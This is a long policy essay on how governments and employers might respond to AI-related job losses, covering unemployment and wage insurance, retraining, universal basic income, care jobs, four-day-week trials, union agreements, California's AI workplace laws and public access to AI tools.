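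Governments could add separate triggers for particular ages, occupations or regions, but the figures for small groups are less reliable. The official unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. People aged 22 to 25 make up roughly one in fourteen of the labour force, so the random error in their unemployment rate is about four times that of the national rate, and a sensitive trigger would produce false alarms. Even the national Sahm rule crossed its threshold in July 2024 without a recession following, partly because more people had started looking for work. Adding a few weeks of unemployment insurance after a false alarm would be fairly harmless, but sending everyone a cheque would be very expensive.

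### Who controls the data?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the US Department of Labor, produces the unemployment rate. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed its commissioner hours after the bureau released weak employment figures. That autumn a government shutdown stopped the bureau from conducting its October household survey, so it never published an unemployment rate for that month. A trigger law would need to protect the statisticians and specify what happens when a figure is missing.

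Private companies hold some of the most useful data. The Stanford study of young workers relied on records from a payroll company, and only AI developers know in detail what people use their models for. Anthropic publishes some of its usage data and wants governments to require reports from all AI developers. An official agency would have to check these reports, since a developer that might have to pay for a benefit has a financial interest in the figures that trigger it.

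Since March 2025, New York's form for announcing mass layoffs has asked employers whether automation, including AI, contributed. By early 2026, none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices had ticked the box, according to press reports. Some of the layoffs may have had nothing to do with AI, but companies also risk bad publicity by saying yes, and a company that blames weak demand is hard to contradict.

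The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired or retrained, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill. Counting vacancies is important because an employer can cut jobs without layoffs by no longer hiring graduates. But the numbers would still depend on each employer's opinion about whether AI was the reason for a decision.

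European Union law already requires employers to give the authorities their reasons for collective redundancies, though it has no separate category for those caused by AI. China has put more of the cost on employers. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised an arbitration ruling that a company had unlawfully dismissed a worker whose job it had automated with AI. The ruling protects existing employees but could make companies more reluctant to hire.

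If a government helps everyone who loses a job, it doesn't have to determine whether AI was the cause. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticises OpenAI's suggestion of industry-specific indicators for this reason, and recommends expanding programmes that cover all unemployed workers. This would cost more, but a dismissed clerk has to pay rent whether her employer replaced her with software or lost a customer. Governments could then use data on AI to decide when to expand the support, but not who could claim it.

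### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance is the easiest programme to expand, because it already exists and pays regardless of why a worker's job disappeared. American states typically replace about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Some are much less generous. Florida pays at most $275 a week, usually for no more than 12 weeks, so an office worker who had earned $1,000 a week would receive $3,300 in total.

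Longer benefits would give people time to change occupation, but might also make them slower to look for work. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that unemployed people search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits run out. Anthropic cites studies of the 2008–09 recession and the pandemic in which extended benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. Both findings can be right, because longer benefits do less harm when jobs are scarce and one person's extra effort mostly takes a job from somebody else. A trigger could therefore lengthen benefits when unemployment is high and shorten them as jobs return.

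People with no earnings record, including graduates who have never had a job, generally cannot claim unemployment insurance, and neither can many freelancers. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that AI could put entry-level jobs out of reach for many graduates. Anthropic suggests monthly payments for people who cannot find a first job after a documented search and for those who have used up their unemployment benefits.

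The administrative problem is just as important. Many states still use old computer systems that could not handle the number of claims during the pandemic. These systems took months to deliver emergency help and paid out billions of dollars improperly. An automatic trigger would help little if the money arrived four months late, and upgrading the systems is worthwhile whatever happens with AI.

Singapore had long avoided unemployment benefits, but in April 2025 it introduced temporary support for lower- and middle-income workers who lose their jobs involuntarily. They can receive up to S$6,000 over six months, starting at S$1,500 a month and falling to S$750, if they take steps such as applying for jobs or training. The scheme isn't limited to job losses caused by AI, which makes it simpler to run.

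### Wage insurance

Unemployment insurance stops when someone takes a job, even if the new job pays much less. Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the difference. If a claims processor who earned $45,000 takes a job at $37,000, a scheme that covers half the loss pays her $4,000 a year.

The best American evidence comes from *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), which studied 76,500 workers at about 1,000 companies covered by Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost jobs because of international trade. Workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance, which covered up to half of their lost pay for up to two years. Younger workers could only get the standard package of training and longer unemployment benefits. People who lose their jobs at 49 and at 50 are otherwise very similar, so a sharp difference in their outcomes is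 probably due to wage insurance.

Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which reduces employment. Hyman and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the same age difference among workers whose TAA applications had been rejected.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised the probability of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. This effect disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the subsidy. Workers just under the age limit earned $68,630 on average in those four years, so the gain was about 26 per cent. Almost all of the gain came from returning to work sooner. Eligible workers were no more likely to find better jobs or move to growing industries, though there was no sign that the subsidy kept them in worse jobs. The government spent less on unemployment benefits and collected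 more tax, which more than covered the cost.

Two earlier schemes abroad had weaker results. Canada's scheme paid 75 per cent of the lost wages, but participants had to find full-time work within 26 weeks. Germany's required workers to apply before they started the new job. Few people used either scheme, so the evaluations were imprecise. More than 40 per cent of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than 26 weeks, which suggests that the Canadian deadline excluded many of those who most needed help.

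Wage insurance looks like the best-supported new benefit for a period when AI eliminates some jobs but leaves plenty of others. But the American results are for people aged about 50, and Hyman and colleagues warn that a much larger scheme could have different effects. If millions of subsidised workers competed for the same vacancies, some would displace other applicants. Employers might also offer lower wages, knowing the government would make up part of the difference. And if AI kept lowering pay in one occupation after another, a two-year subsidy would run out while the worker's income was still falling.

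Some people will also find wage insurance unfair. Two receptionists with the same salary would receive different payments because one used to be an accountant. Dynan and colleagues suggest funding wage insurance with a tax on employed workers, so that people would be paying to insure their current wages.

### Retraining

Retraining could help people avoid a permanent pay cut if they learn skills employers will still want. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines training funded from 2012 to 2024 by the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main federal law on job training. It compares trainees with similar people who received only help searching for a job. Customer-service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common trainees with high exposure to AI, according to an interview about the study (Harvard Gazette,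 2025).

Before 2020, training raised these exposed workers' earnings by about $1,000 a quarter. By 2022–2024 the gain had reached $3,000 a quarter. Most of it came from workers moving into occupations less exposed to AI, and a smaller part from programmes that taught skills that complement AI. In an earlier version of the study, with data up to 2023, exposed workers gained 25 per cent less from training than others did, and those who aimed for AI-intensive occupations had an earnings penalty. A cashier may therefore gain more from training as an electrician than from training for a job that uses AI heavily.

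These large gains may overstate what training would achieve for everyone. People who choose a course may be more motivated than similar people who don't, and employers were unusually short of workers in 2022. Trainees also raised their pay mainly by moving into work less exposed to AI, which would get harder as AI became able to do more kinds of work.

Most people who use the US workforce system under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) receive little training. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) finds that only a very small share of the WIOA participants in its sample had formal retraining, but stresses that weak results for the present programme would not prove that retraining fails in general. Relative to GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth as much on training and employment services as the average advanced economy, according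 to Dynan and colleagues.

The most encouraging experiments involve sector-based training, which prepares people for specific jobs that local employers need to fill. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of these programmes in 2022 and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 per cent. The programmes screen applicants, then combine technical training with workplace skills and practical support. Because the trials assigned people at random, their evidence is stronger than a comparison of volunteers with non-volunteers, but it applies only to people who passed the screening. A programme that works for a small, carefully chosen group may not work on a much larger scale, especially if local employers have too few vacancies.

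TAA offered displaced workers a more generous package, with up to three years of training and allowances for job search and relocation. One study that Dynan and colleagues cite found that TAA raised workers' earnings over the following decade, though the effect had faded by the end. But an official evaluation in 2012 found that participants still earned less than comparable workers four years after losing their jobs. Using data from Virginia, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* that TAA's training and its wage insurance may have similar long-run effects. If so, older workers lose little by taking a job with wage insurance instead of spending two years in training.

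US workers could get Trade Adjustment Assistance only if the government accepted that trade had cost them their jobs. The programme has lapsed, and nobody who lost a job after 30 June 2022 can receive it. The European Union has a similar fund for large redundancies, and since 2021 it has covered job losses from any cause, including automation. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed letting the fund help workers before their employer dismisses them. This is sensible, because someone who starts a course while still employed spends less time without pay. But the fund can spend only around €30 million a year in 2018 prices, which would train 3,000 people across the EU if a course costs €10,000.

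### Portable benefits

An American who loses a job often loses health insurance as well. Many workers already have a legal right to keep their employer's plan for 18 months, but they may have to pay the full cost plus a 2 per cent fee. The average employer plan for a family cost nearly $27,000 in 2025, so keeping it would cost about $2,300 a month, and a benefit that workers can take with them can still be unaffordable without a salary.

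OpenAI's proposal would therefore help most if someone other than the unemployed worker kept paying. The government could pay directly, or every employer could pay into an individual account in proportion to the hours someone worked, so that a person with three part-time jobs built up the same benefits as a person with one full-time job. But employers' contributions would stop when the person stopped working, so the accounts would suit a workforce that changes jobs often much better than one with permanently less work.

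The strongest evidence for benefits that workers keep when they change jobs concerns people who are still employed. In 1994 Brigitte Madrian estimated that employer health insurance reduced voluntary job changes by about 25 per cent among the people who had it. Separating insurance from employment could therefore help workers leave a declining occupation before their employer dismissed them, although it would not create new jobs for them.

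Recent American laws are more modest than OpenAI's idea. A 2023 Utah law lets companies contribute to benefits for freelancers without making them employees, and Alabama and Tennessee passed similar laws in 2025. A delivery driver might gain some savings or accident insurance, but only if the company chose to pay. Unions worry that such laws make it easier for companies to avoid hiring people as employees.

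### Universal basic income

All of these benefits assume that most people will eventually find another job, whereas universal basic income (UBI) would pay everyone regularly whether or not they worked. It would also reach groups that unemployment insurance misses, such as new graduates and parents returning to work, and officials wouldn't have to decide whether someone had lost a job to AI.

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the largest recent American trial of cash payments. From 2020 it gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40, and their household incomes averaged about $30,000, so the larger payment equalled about 40 per cent of that.

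The researchers published their first results in 2024. People who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, or roughly eight days a year. Their labour force participation was 2 percentage points lower, or nearly 4 in a later version of the paper. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, which offset an eighth of the $12,000 they received. They spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else, and the researchers found no clear improvement in the quality of their jobs.

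The payments of $1,000 a month had disappointing effects on health over three years. Participants were considerably less stressed and more food secure in the first year, but these gains had largely gone by the second. The researchers found no improvement in physical health, although participants used more medical care, including dental and hospital care. People valued the money, and many spent it on basics such as food, rent and transport or on helping relatives, but it did not greatly change their careers in that time.

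These results are good evidence about adding a temporary payment to the incomes of poor people who can find work, but much weaker evidence about an economy in which most people can't. Everyone who received the money in the trial was better off, whereas a bookkeeper who lost a $49,000 salary and received $12,000 would be far poorer. The trial had an end date, so participants had a good reason to stay in work. It was also too small to affect local rents or wages, and nobody had to pay higher taxes to fund it. Economists usually count a fall in working hours as a drawback of UBI, but Dynan and colleagues point out that it might hardly matter if there were permanently too few jobs.

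A universal basic income (UBI) of $12,000 a year for each of about 342 million US residents would cost $4.1 trillion, more than three-quarters of federal revenue in 2025. Dynan and colleagues consider $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for a single person. That would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defence and interest.

These are gross costs, and many people would pay back in tax what they received. Suppose a flat 20 per cent tax funds a payment of $12,000. Someone with an income of $60,000 pays $12,000 in tax and breaks even, someone with $30,000 gains $6,000, and someone with $200,000 loses $28,000. The net transfer from richer to poorer people is therefore much smaller than $4.1 trillion. But the 20 per cent tax would come on top of existing taxes.

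Replacing current benefits with a universal basic income (UBI) would save money but leave the people who rely on them worse off. A UBI of $15,000 a year is less than two-thirds of the average Social Security pension. Research that Dynan and colleagues cite finds that UBI would give childless adults who are neither old nor disabled a much larger share of the money than existing programmes do.

The source of the money becomes critical if AI replaces most labour. A UBI of $12,000 costs about 13 per cent of GDP. A tax on wages would need a rate of 22 per cent to pay for it if wages make up 60 per cent of income, but 65 per cent if their share fell to 20 per cent. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend funding UBI from taxes on capital and linking it to capital income, so that payments rise with capital's share of the economy. Payments would also fall when profits did, so the scheme would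 need the same kind of averaging as a wealth fund.

UBI is a poor response to the amount of disruption visible in 2026, because most of the money would go to people who still have jobs. The case for it becomes much stronger if paid work disappears for a large part of the population. Anthropic similarly lists UBI as a candidate only for its most severe tier. A government could prepare by making sure it can pay everyone quickly, which would also be useful in an ordinary recession or a pandemic.

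### Jobs in care

Money does not replace everything people get from work. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 67 per cent thought a future in which robots did almost any job better and more cheaply would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. When asked how people should get an income in such a future, 39 per cent chose a guaranteed public job and 31 per cent chose a universal payment. An experiment in a refugee camp found that employment improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone, and two-thirds of those employed would have given up pay to keep working for a while. Life in a refugee camp is very unusual, but the result is still a reason not to treat lost work as only lost income.

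OpenAI wants to expand jobs in care, among other fields, and Dynan and colleagues consider care the most promising kind of public job. An ageing population will need more of it, many families cannot afford it, and some types require little equipment or specialised training. Public employment on a large scale has a precedent in the 1930s, when two New Deal programmes each employed about 3 million Americans, out of a labour force of about 50 million, mostly on public works. Construction now requires more skill and machinery, so it could not absorb untrained people as easily.

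The main weakness of moving displaced workers into care jobs is low pay. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median home health or personal care aide earned about $34,900 in 2024, compared with $42,800 for a customer-service representative and $133,000 for a software developer. A customer-service representative who became an aide would take a pay cut of 18 per cent, and a developer would take one of nearly three-quarters. Wage insurance could cover half of the representative's loss for two years, but after that she would bear all of it.

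Care pays badly partly because one aide can look after only a few people, so new technology doesn't raise her output much. Care is paid for mostly by families with limited budgets and by Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. If a million people lost their jobs to AI and all applied for care work, wages would probably fall further, just as many families became less able to pay for care. OpenAI's proposal therefore depends on public money.

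Raising the pay of about 4.3 million care aides by $8,000, to roughly what a customer-service representative earns, would cost about $34 billion a year before payroll taxes. Creating another million jobs at the new wage would cost about $43 billion in pay, about 1 per cent of the cost of giving everyone a basic income of $12,000. But those jobs would directly employ only a million people, and in Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario 6 per cent fewer people are in work, or around 10 million. Few countries could recruit that many carers quickly, and not everyone who loses an office job would be good at looking after someone with dementia.

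OpenAI's family benefit would pay people for care they already provide at home. It could help someone who had left a job to look after a parent, and it would not require an employer or a vacancy. But AARP, an organisation for older people, estimated in 2025 that about 63 million Americans care for a relative or friend. Paying each of them even $500 a month would cost $378 billion a year. A smaller programme would have to limit which carers qualify, probably by their hours of care or how ill the person they look after is. The benefit could also keep some people, mostly women, out of better-paid work, unless families could choose affordable professional care instead.

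## Should employers share the gains through shorter hours, benefits and a say in how AI is used?

Most people will probably keep their jobs in the early years of advanced AI, and what they gain from it will depend heavily on their employers. Under OpenAI's "efficiency dividend", employers would use the money AI saves them to offer shorter hours or better benefits. OpenAI's summary also includes higher pay. The government would not pay for any of this, so employers would need some other reason to share the savings.

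### What an employer can do with the savings

To produce as much in a 32-hour week as in a 40-hour one, workers need to produce 25 per cent more per hour (40 ÷ 32 = 1.25). Suppose an insurer's claims office employs 20 people, each of whom earns $60,000 a year and settles one claim an hour. The insurer pays $40,000 a year for an AI system that raises each person's rate to 1.25 claims an hour. The table shows some of the insurer's choices, assuming 50 working weeks a year.

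| Choice | Staff | Weekly hours each | Claims per week | Yearly cost | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 40 | 800 | $1.2 million | $30.00 |
| Settle more claims | 20 | 40 | 1,000 | $1.24 million | $24.80 |
| Dismiss four people | 16 | 40 | 800 | $1 million | $25.00 |
| 36-hour week | 20 | 36 | 900 | $1.24 million | $27.56 |
| 32-hour week | 20 | 32 | 800 | $1.24 million | $31.00 |

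The 32-hour week gives the whole gain to the staff, while the insurer still pays for the AI system. OpenAI's proposed trials would work this way, holding both pay and output constant (last row of the table). An employer would lose money on such a trial unless the shorter week saved money elsewhere, perhaps by reducing staff turnover. If replacing an employee costs $15,000, keeping three who would otherwise have left each year would cover the cost of the AI system.

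Dismissing four people saves the insurer $200,000 a year. If it shared half of that with the 16 who remained, it could put $6,250 a year into each person's pension or pay it as a bonus. The four dismissed workers would get none of this money and would have to rely on public support.

Competition makes it harder for employers to share the gains. If rival insurers bought the same AI system and dismissed staff, they could base their prices on a cost of $25 a claim, and the insurer with the 32-hour week would struggle to match those prices. Customers would then receive most of the savings. An insurer whose rivals could not copy it would keep the savings as profit, but would have little reason to share them unless its staff could bargain or find better jobs elsewhere.

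*Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), by Patrick Kline and colleagues, found that when American companies won valuable patents, workers received about 30 cents of every extra dollar the patents brought in. Most of it went to men and to people in the top half of the pay scale. The claim in *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* that American companies have never voluntarily shared productivity gains is therefore too strong. But workers' share of the gains from AI could easily be smaller, because a patent stops competitors from copying an invention, whereas competitors can subscribe to the same AI model. Salvaggio notes that there is still no solid data on how the productivity gains from language models are distributed.

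OpenAI wants governments to encourage employers to run the trials but doesn't say how. A subsidy would have to be large, because in the example the 32-hour week costs $240,000 a year more than dismissing four people, or $12,000 for each of the 20 staff. When France cut its standard week from 39 to 35 hours around 2000, it partly subsidized employers by reducing their social security contributions.

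A law could instead shorten the week for everyone. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in 2024 that would have lowered the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32 over four years, without a loss of pay. The insurer's domestic rivals would then have to pay overtime to keep 16 people on 40 hours, so they could not undercut it that way, though foreign rivals could. But such a law would also apply to employers whose productivity had not risen, such as a small restaurant.

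### Evidence from four-day weeks

Researchers often call the four-day week a "100–80–100" model, meaning 100 per cent of the previous performance in 80 per cent of the hours for 100 per cent of the pay. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* distinguishes it from part-time work, which reduces pay, and from compressed hours, which fit the same 40 hours into fewer days.

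Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues published the largest study of the four-day week in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025. It covered 2,896 employees at 141 companies in six countries, including the United States, Britain and Australia. According to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, each company spent about eight weeks reorganising its work beforehand, for instance by dropping unnecessary meetings. Six months after the change, employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction, and better mental and physical health than they had two weeks before it. More than 90 per cent of the companies kept the four-day week.

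The researchers compared these employees with 285 people at 12 companies that had not changed their hours. The news service Scimex reports that working time fell by about five hours a week, less than the eight hours in a full day off. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 35 without losing output requires 14 per cent more output per hour, so many of these companies did not need the 25 per cent increase that OpenAI's trials would require.

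The 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the companies volunteered. If 100 companies out of 1,000 think a four-day week would suit them, and 90 of those keep it after a trial, we learn little about the other 900. Employees also rated their own wellbeing and performance, and may have exaggerated the benefits to keep their day off. Fan and colleagues did not measure company-wide productivity. Fan takes the companies' decision to continue as a sign that they weren't worried about profits, which is reasonable but indirect evidence.

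The follow-up lasted only 12 months from the start of each trial. Scientific American reports that wellbeing stayed high, although *A four day week could be the best employee benefit* adds that job satisfaction had begun to slip back. The trials tested better organisation rather than AI, so a company that has already cut unnecessary meetings will need to find the next 25 per cent elsewhere.

In longer trials in Iceland, from 2015 to 2019, the national government and Reykjavik's city council cut the working week for about 2,500 people, over 1 per cent of the country's workforce, from 40 hours to 35 or 36 at full pay. *Going Public* (Haraldsson and Kellam, 2021) reported that output and services stayed the same or improved in most workplaces, at no net cost to either authority. The trials covered offices, police stations and social services, but they cut the week by only four or five hours,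 while a 32-hour week would require a cut of eight.

Unions then negotiated contracts that gave 86 per cent of the workforce shorter hours or a right to seek them, but fewer people benefited in practice. *On firmer ground* (Haraldsson, Kellam and Trickett, 2024) reports that in a survey from late 2021 to mid-2022, 59 per cent of workers said they had been offered shorter hours in the previous two years, and 51 per cent had used them. The share was 71 per cent in national government and 41 per cent in the private sector. It was 21 per cent in hotels and hospitality and 10 per cent in fishing and farming. The most common arrangement was one shorter day a week, and only 6 per cent reported a whole day off every fortnight.

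Among people whose hours had fallen, 62 per cent were more satisfied with their working time and 4 per cent were less satisfied. The institutes behind the Icelandic reports favour shorter hours, but a university research institute ran the survey. Haraldsson and colleagues also recommend more staff for health, social care and education, where workloads remain high. The need for extra staff limits the policy. A hospital that needs one nurse on a ward at all times can cover a day with three eight-hour shifts, but needs four if each lasts six hours. AI might write the nurses' notes, but the hospital would still have to staff all four shifts.

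*Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* (Utzet, Soler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of shorter hours at full pay. Work–life balance improved in all the studies that measured it. Mental health improved in 82 per cent and general health in 58 per cent of those that measured each. Only two of the 15 studies assigned workplaces at random, and five of the seven Swedish studies analysed the same group of people. A large French study of workers at the state electricity and gas companies found no clear overall effect on health, and manual workers rated their health worse after the change. In several studies, women spent much of the freed time on housework and care, while men did only slightly more of this work than before.

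Shorter hours seem to benefit workers, at least in workplaces that chose them. Nobody has shown that an ordinary employer can cut a fifth of its hours without losing output. The trials OpenAI proposes could help settle this if governments picked companies by lottery from a list of volunteers, started half of them a year later than the rest, and measured their output.

### What a formal say could mean

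OpenAI wants workers to have a "formal way to collaborate with management," which could mean anything from consultation alone to collective bargaining. Through collective bargaining, a union can negotiate a contract that sets enforceable limits on AI.

German works councils have powers between these two. Employees can elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor people's behaviour or performance, and an arbitration panel decides if they cannot agree. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has been entitled to an outside expert. A council cannot forbid an employer to replace people with software, but in larger workplaces it can usually obtain compensation for those who lose their jobs.

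These powers depend heavily on whether the technology monitors staff. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court ruled that a works council could not stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts, partly because the employer could not see what they did in those accounts. A works council may therefore have less say over an AI system that threatens jobs but doesn't monitor staff than over a workplace camera.

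Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019) compared German workplaces with and without works councils. Those with councils generally had less digital technology, but councils were associated with more of it where many employees did physically demanding work. This fits OpenAI's idea that workers would direct AI towards exhausting tasks first. The comparison does not prove that councils caused these differences, because employees decide whether to elect one and may do so when they are already worried about new technology.

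Research on company boards has a better natural experiment. Germany used to require all stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, but dropped the rule for smaller companies founded after August 1994. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) compared companies founded just before and just after that date in *Labor in the Boardroom*. The seats had no measurable effect on wages, and companies that had them invested more. Worker directors therefore don't seem to deter investment, but they are also unlikely to deliver an efficiency dividend, since shareholders can outvote them.

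American companies could not simply copy the German councils, because a 1935 law aimed at sham unions bars employers from setting up or controlling a staff body that negotiates over working conditions. Unions represent only a small minority of private-sector workers, so giving the rest a formal say might require Congress to change that law.

### What unions have won since 2023

Some American unions have already secured limits on AI. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the resulting contract, studios could not require writers to use AI, had to tell them if material they were given was AI-generated, and could not treat AI text as source material to pay a writer less for adapting it. Later that year, film and television actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves.

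In November 2023, hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas negotiated protection against losing their jobs to technology, including severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service. Around the same time, Microsoft agreed with a union of video-game testers to give notice when AI might affect their work, and to negotiate over it if the union asked.

After a three-day strike in October 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts obtained a six-year contract that raised pay by 62 per cent and kept a ban on fully automated terminals. The ban protects current dockworkers, but if automation would make the ports cheaper to run, importers and their customers bear the extra cost.

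These agreements mostly control how employers introduce AI or compensate people it displaces. None gives workers a fixed share of the savings. The workers who won these agreements could also stop production quickly, whereas a customer-service agent without a union has no comparable way to make an employer negotiate.

### New laws on AI decisions at work

Legislation can protect workers who don't belong to a union. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed several California bills on AI at work on 30 September 2026, saying that AI should not expand opportunity "at the expense of workers and families". The best known, SB 947 (the "No Robo Bosses Act"), prohibits employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based solely on an automated system. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechRadar's *California Governor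 Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026).

If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must check the result against the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absence. If the reviewer finds that the employee was on protected leave, the employer cannot use the result. Otherwise the employer can act on it, but must tell the employee in writing that it relied mainly on an automated system and, if asked, describe the employee's data that the system used.

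Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* mentions complaints by Meta employees that, in choosing whom to lay off, the company's AI tools disproportionately selected people who had taken medical leave. SB 947 would make such a mistake easier to discover, but an employer could avoid giving notice by claiming that the software was only one of several factors.

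Newsom had vetoed a broader version in October 2025. That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and restricted the use of customer ratings. He objected that it imposed notices on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The version he signed leaves out contractors, so it does not protect a delivery driver who works as one.

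Two companion laws take effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, with a safety exception whose scope is still unclear, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. When AI or other automation substantially causes a mass layoff, SB 951 requires the employer's notice to identify the jobs affected, the tasks being automated and the type of technology. This is more informative than the tick-box on New York's layoff form, but employers still decide whether automation was a substantial cause.

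Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026, and requires employers to tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and dismissal. In February 2025, the European Union banned most uses of AI to infer emotions at work. Its directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers many drivers and couriers, the kinds of workers California left out.

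None of these laws stops an employer from replacing people with AI. The California insurer in the earlier example could still dismiss four claims handlers, or all 20, as long as a manager made the decision.

### Can workers secure their rights in advance?

The main objection to relying on worker voice is that workers lose bargaining power as they become easier to replace. Suppose a strike costs a company $1 million a week and the union's demands would cost it $10 million. The company does better by giving in if it expects the strike to last more than ten weeks. If AI could keep 90 per cent of the work going, the strike would cost only $100,000 a week, and workers would have to hold out for almost two years. (Citizens might lose influence over governments in a similar way.)

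A shorter week has the same weakness. It spreads the remaining work among more people, so it helps while AI makes each person more productive. Once AI can do the whole job for less than a person's wage, an employer has no reason to keep anyone on 32 hours either.

Supporters of early action reply that workers can secure their rights while employers still need their labor, and would be in a much weaker position to negotiate once AI can do most of the work. The screenwriters secured theirs in 2023, when AI could not yet write a usable script alone. A contract or law signed today stays in force even if the workers it protects could no longer win it later.

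The reply works better for some rights than for others. The screenwriters' contract lasted three years and the dockworkers' lasts six, so both groups have to bargain again after AI has improved. A law lasts until a legislature repeals it, but an employer can often avoid its costs by hiring fewer people. A new company with no employees also has nobody to consult and no union contract to follow.

Money that workers already own is harder for employers to take back than shorter hours or a say in how AI is used. An employee keeps a vested pension contribution even if she loses her job the next day, but she loses her right to be consulted. Workers who expect AI to replace them fairly soon should therefore put more weight on pensions, shares and guaranteed severance than on a permanently shorter week. Shorter hours and a say in how employers use AI are worth more to workers who expect it to remain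 a tool for decades.

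## Who should get access to AI, and who should pay for the power it needs?

OpenAI's "Right to AI" would cover workers, small businesses, schools, libraries and poorer communities. A self-employed bookkeeper, for example, has no employer to share savings from AI with her, so her gains depend on whether she can afford good tools and use them well. Serving all these groups would take a lot of computing power and electricity, and the public could end up paying for both.

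### What would a right to AI guarantee?

OpenAI's comparison with literacy and electricity is about basic access, but Chris Lehane described a broader right in an August 2025 article for Semafor. He wanted AI tools to be safe and keep improving, and he wanted people to be able to change provider and take their data with them. Portable data would help a bookkeeper switch from an AI system that had learned her clients' habits. It would also help OpenAI compete with the large platforms that Lehane accused of favouring their own products.

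Lehane noted that most of OpenAI's users already pay nothing. But a company can slow down or withdraw its free version, whereas American electricity companies generally have a legal duty to serve everyone in their area at regulated prices. OpenAI has not proposed a similar duty for AI companies, so its "right" is closer to a spending programme.

*Position: The Right to AI* (2025) uses "right to AI" to mean people's right to shape, criticise and govern the AI systems that affect them. A school with free subscriptions would have OpenAI's version of the right, but might have no way to challenge a system that kept marking its pupils' essays unfairly. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, by a university librarian, similarly argues that OpenAI treats libraries as places to hand out AI but gives them no say over copyright, preservation or disputes about where information came from.

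Access alone may also achieve little. In the late 1990s the United States began subsidising internet connections for schools and libraries. Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan found that by 2000 the subsidy had greatly increased the number of connected classrooms in California, but found no measurable effect on test scores.

AI tools can harm learning if pupils use them badly. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some pupils an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. These pupils solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but scored 17 per cent worse in a later exam that they all took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. A school might therefore gain more from training its teachers and choosing the right software than from buying a stronger model.

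### Subscriptions, public computers and personal allotments

The simplest way to widen access is for the government to pay for subscriptions. At $20 a month, a common price for a basic paid plan, 10 million subscriptions would cost $2.4 billion a year. AI companies would gain immediately, because many of the subscriptions would go to people who already use the free version. They may also gain later, if pupils who learn with one company's product keep using it at work.

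Companies sometimes give access away for the same reason. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, one of its cheaper paid plans. A government that pays full price may therefore be buying what a company would have provided for much less. Vouchers that people could spend with any provider would at least make the companies compete. The essay *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* makes a related complaint about the API credits in OpenAI's grant programme, comparing them to a coupon for the company's own store.

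Public computing centres serve people who need more than a chatbot, such as a university team that wants to train a model or repeat a company's safety tests. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites a study of 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences. The study found that as deep learning spread, large technology companies and elite universities became more prominent in this research, while other universities lost ground. Unequal access to computing power was probably an important reason. Marciniak also warns that researchers who rely on a company's models or credits may choose questions that suit that company.

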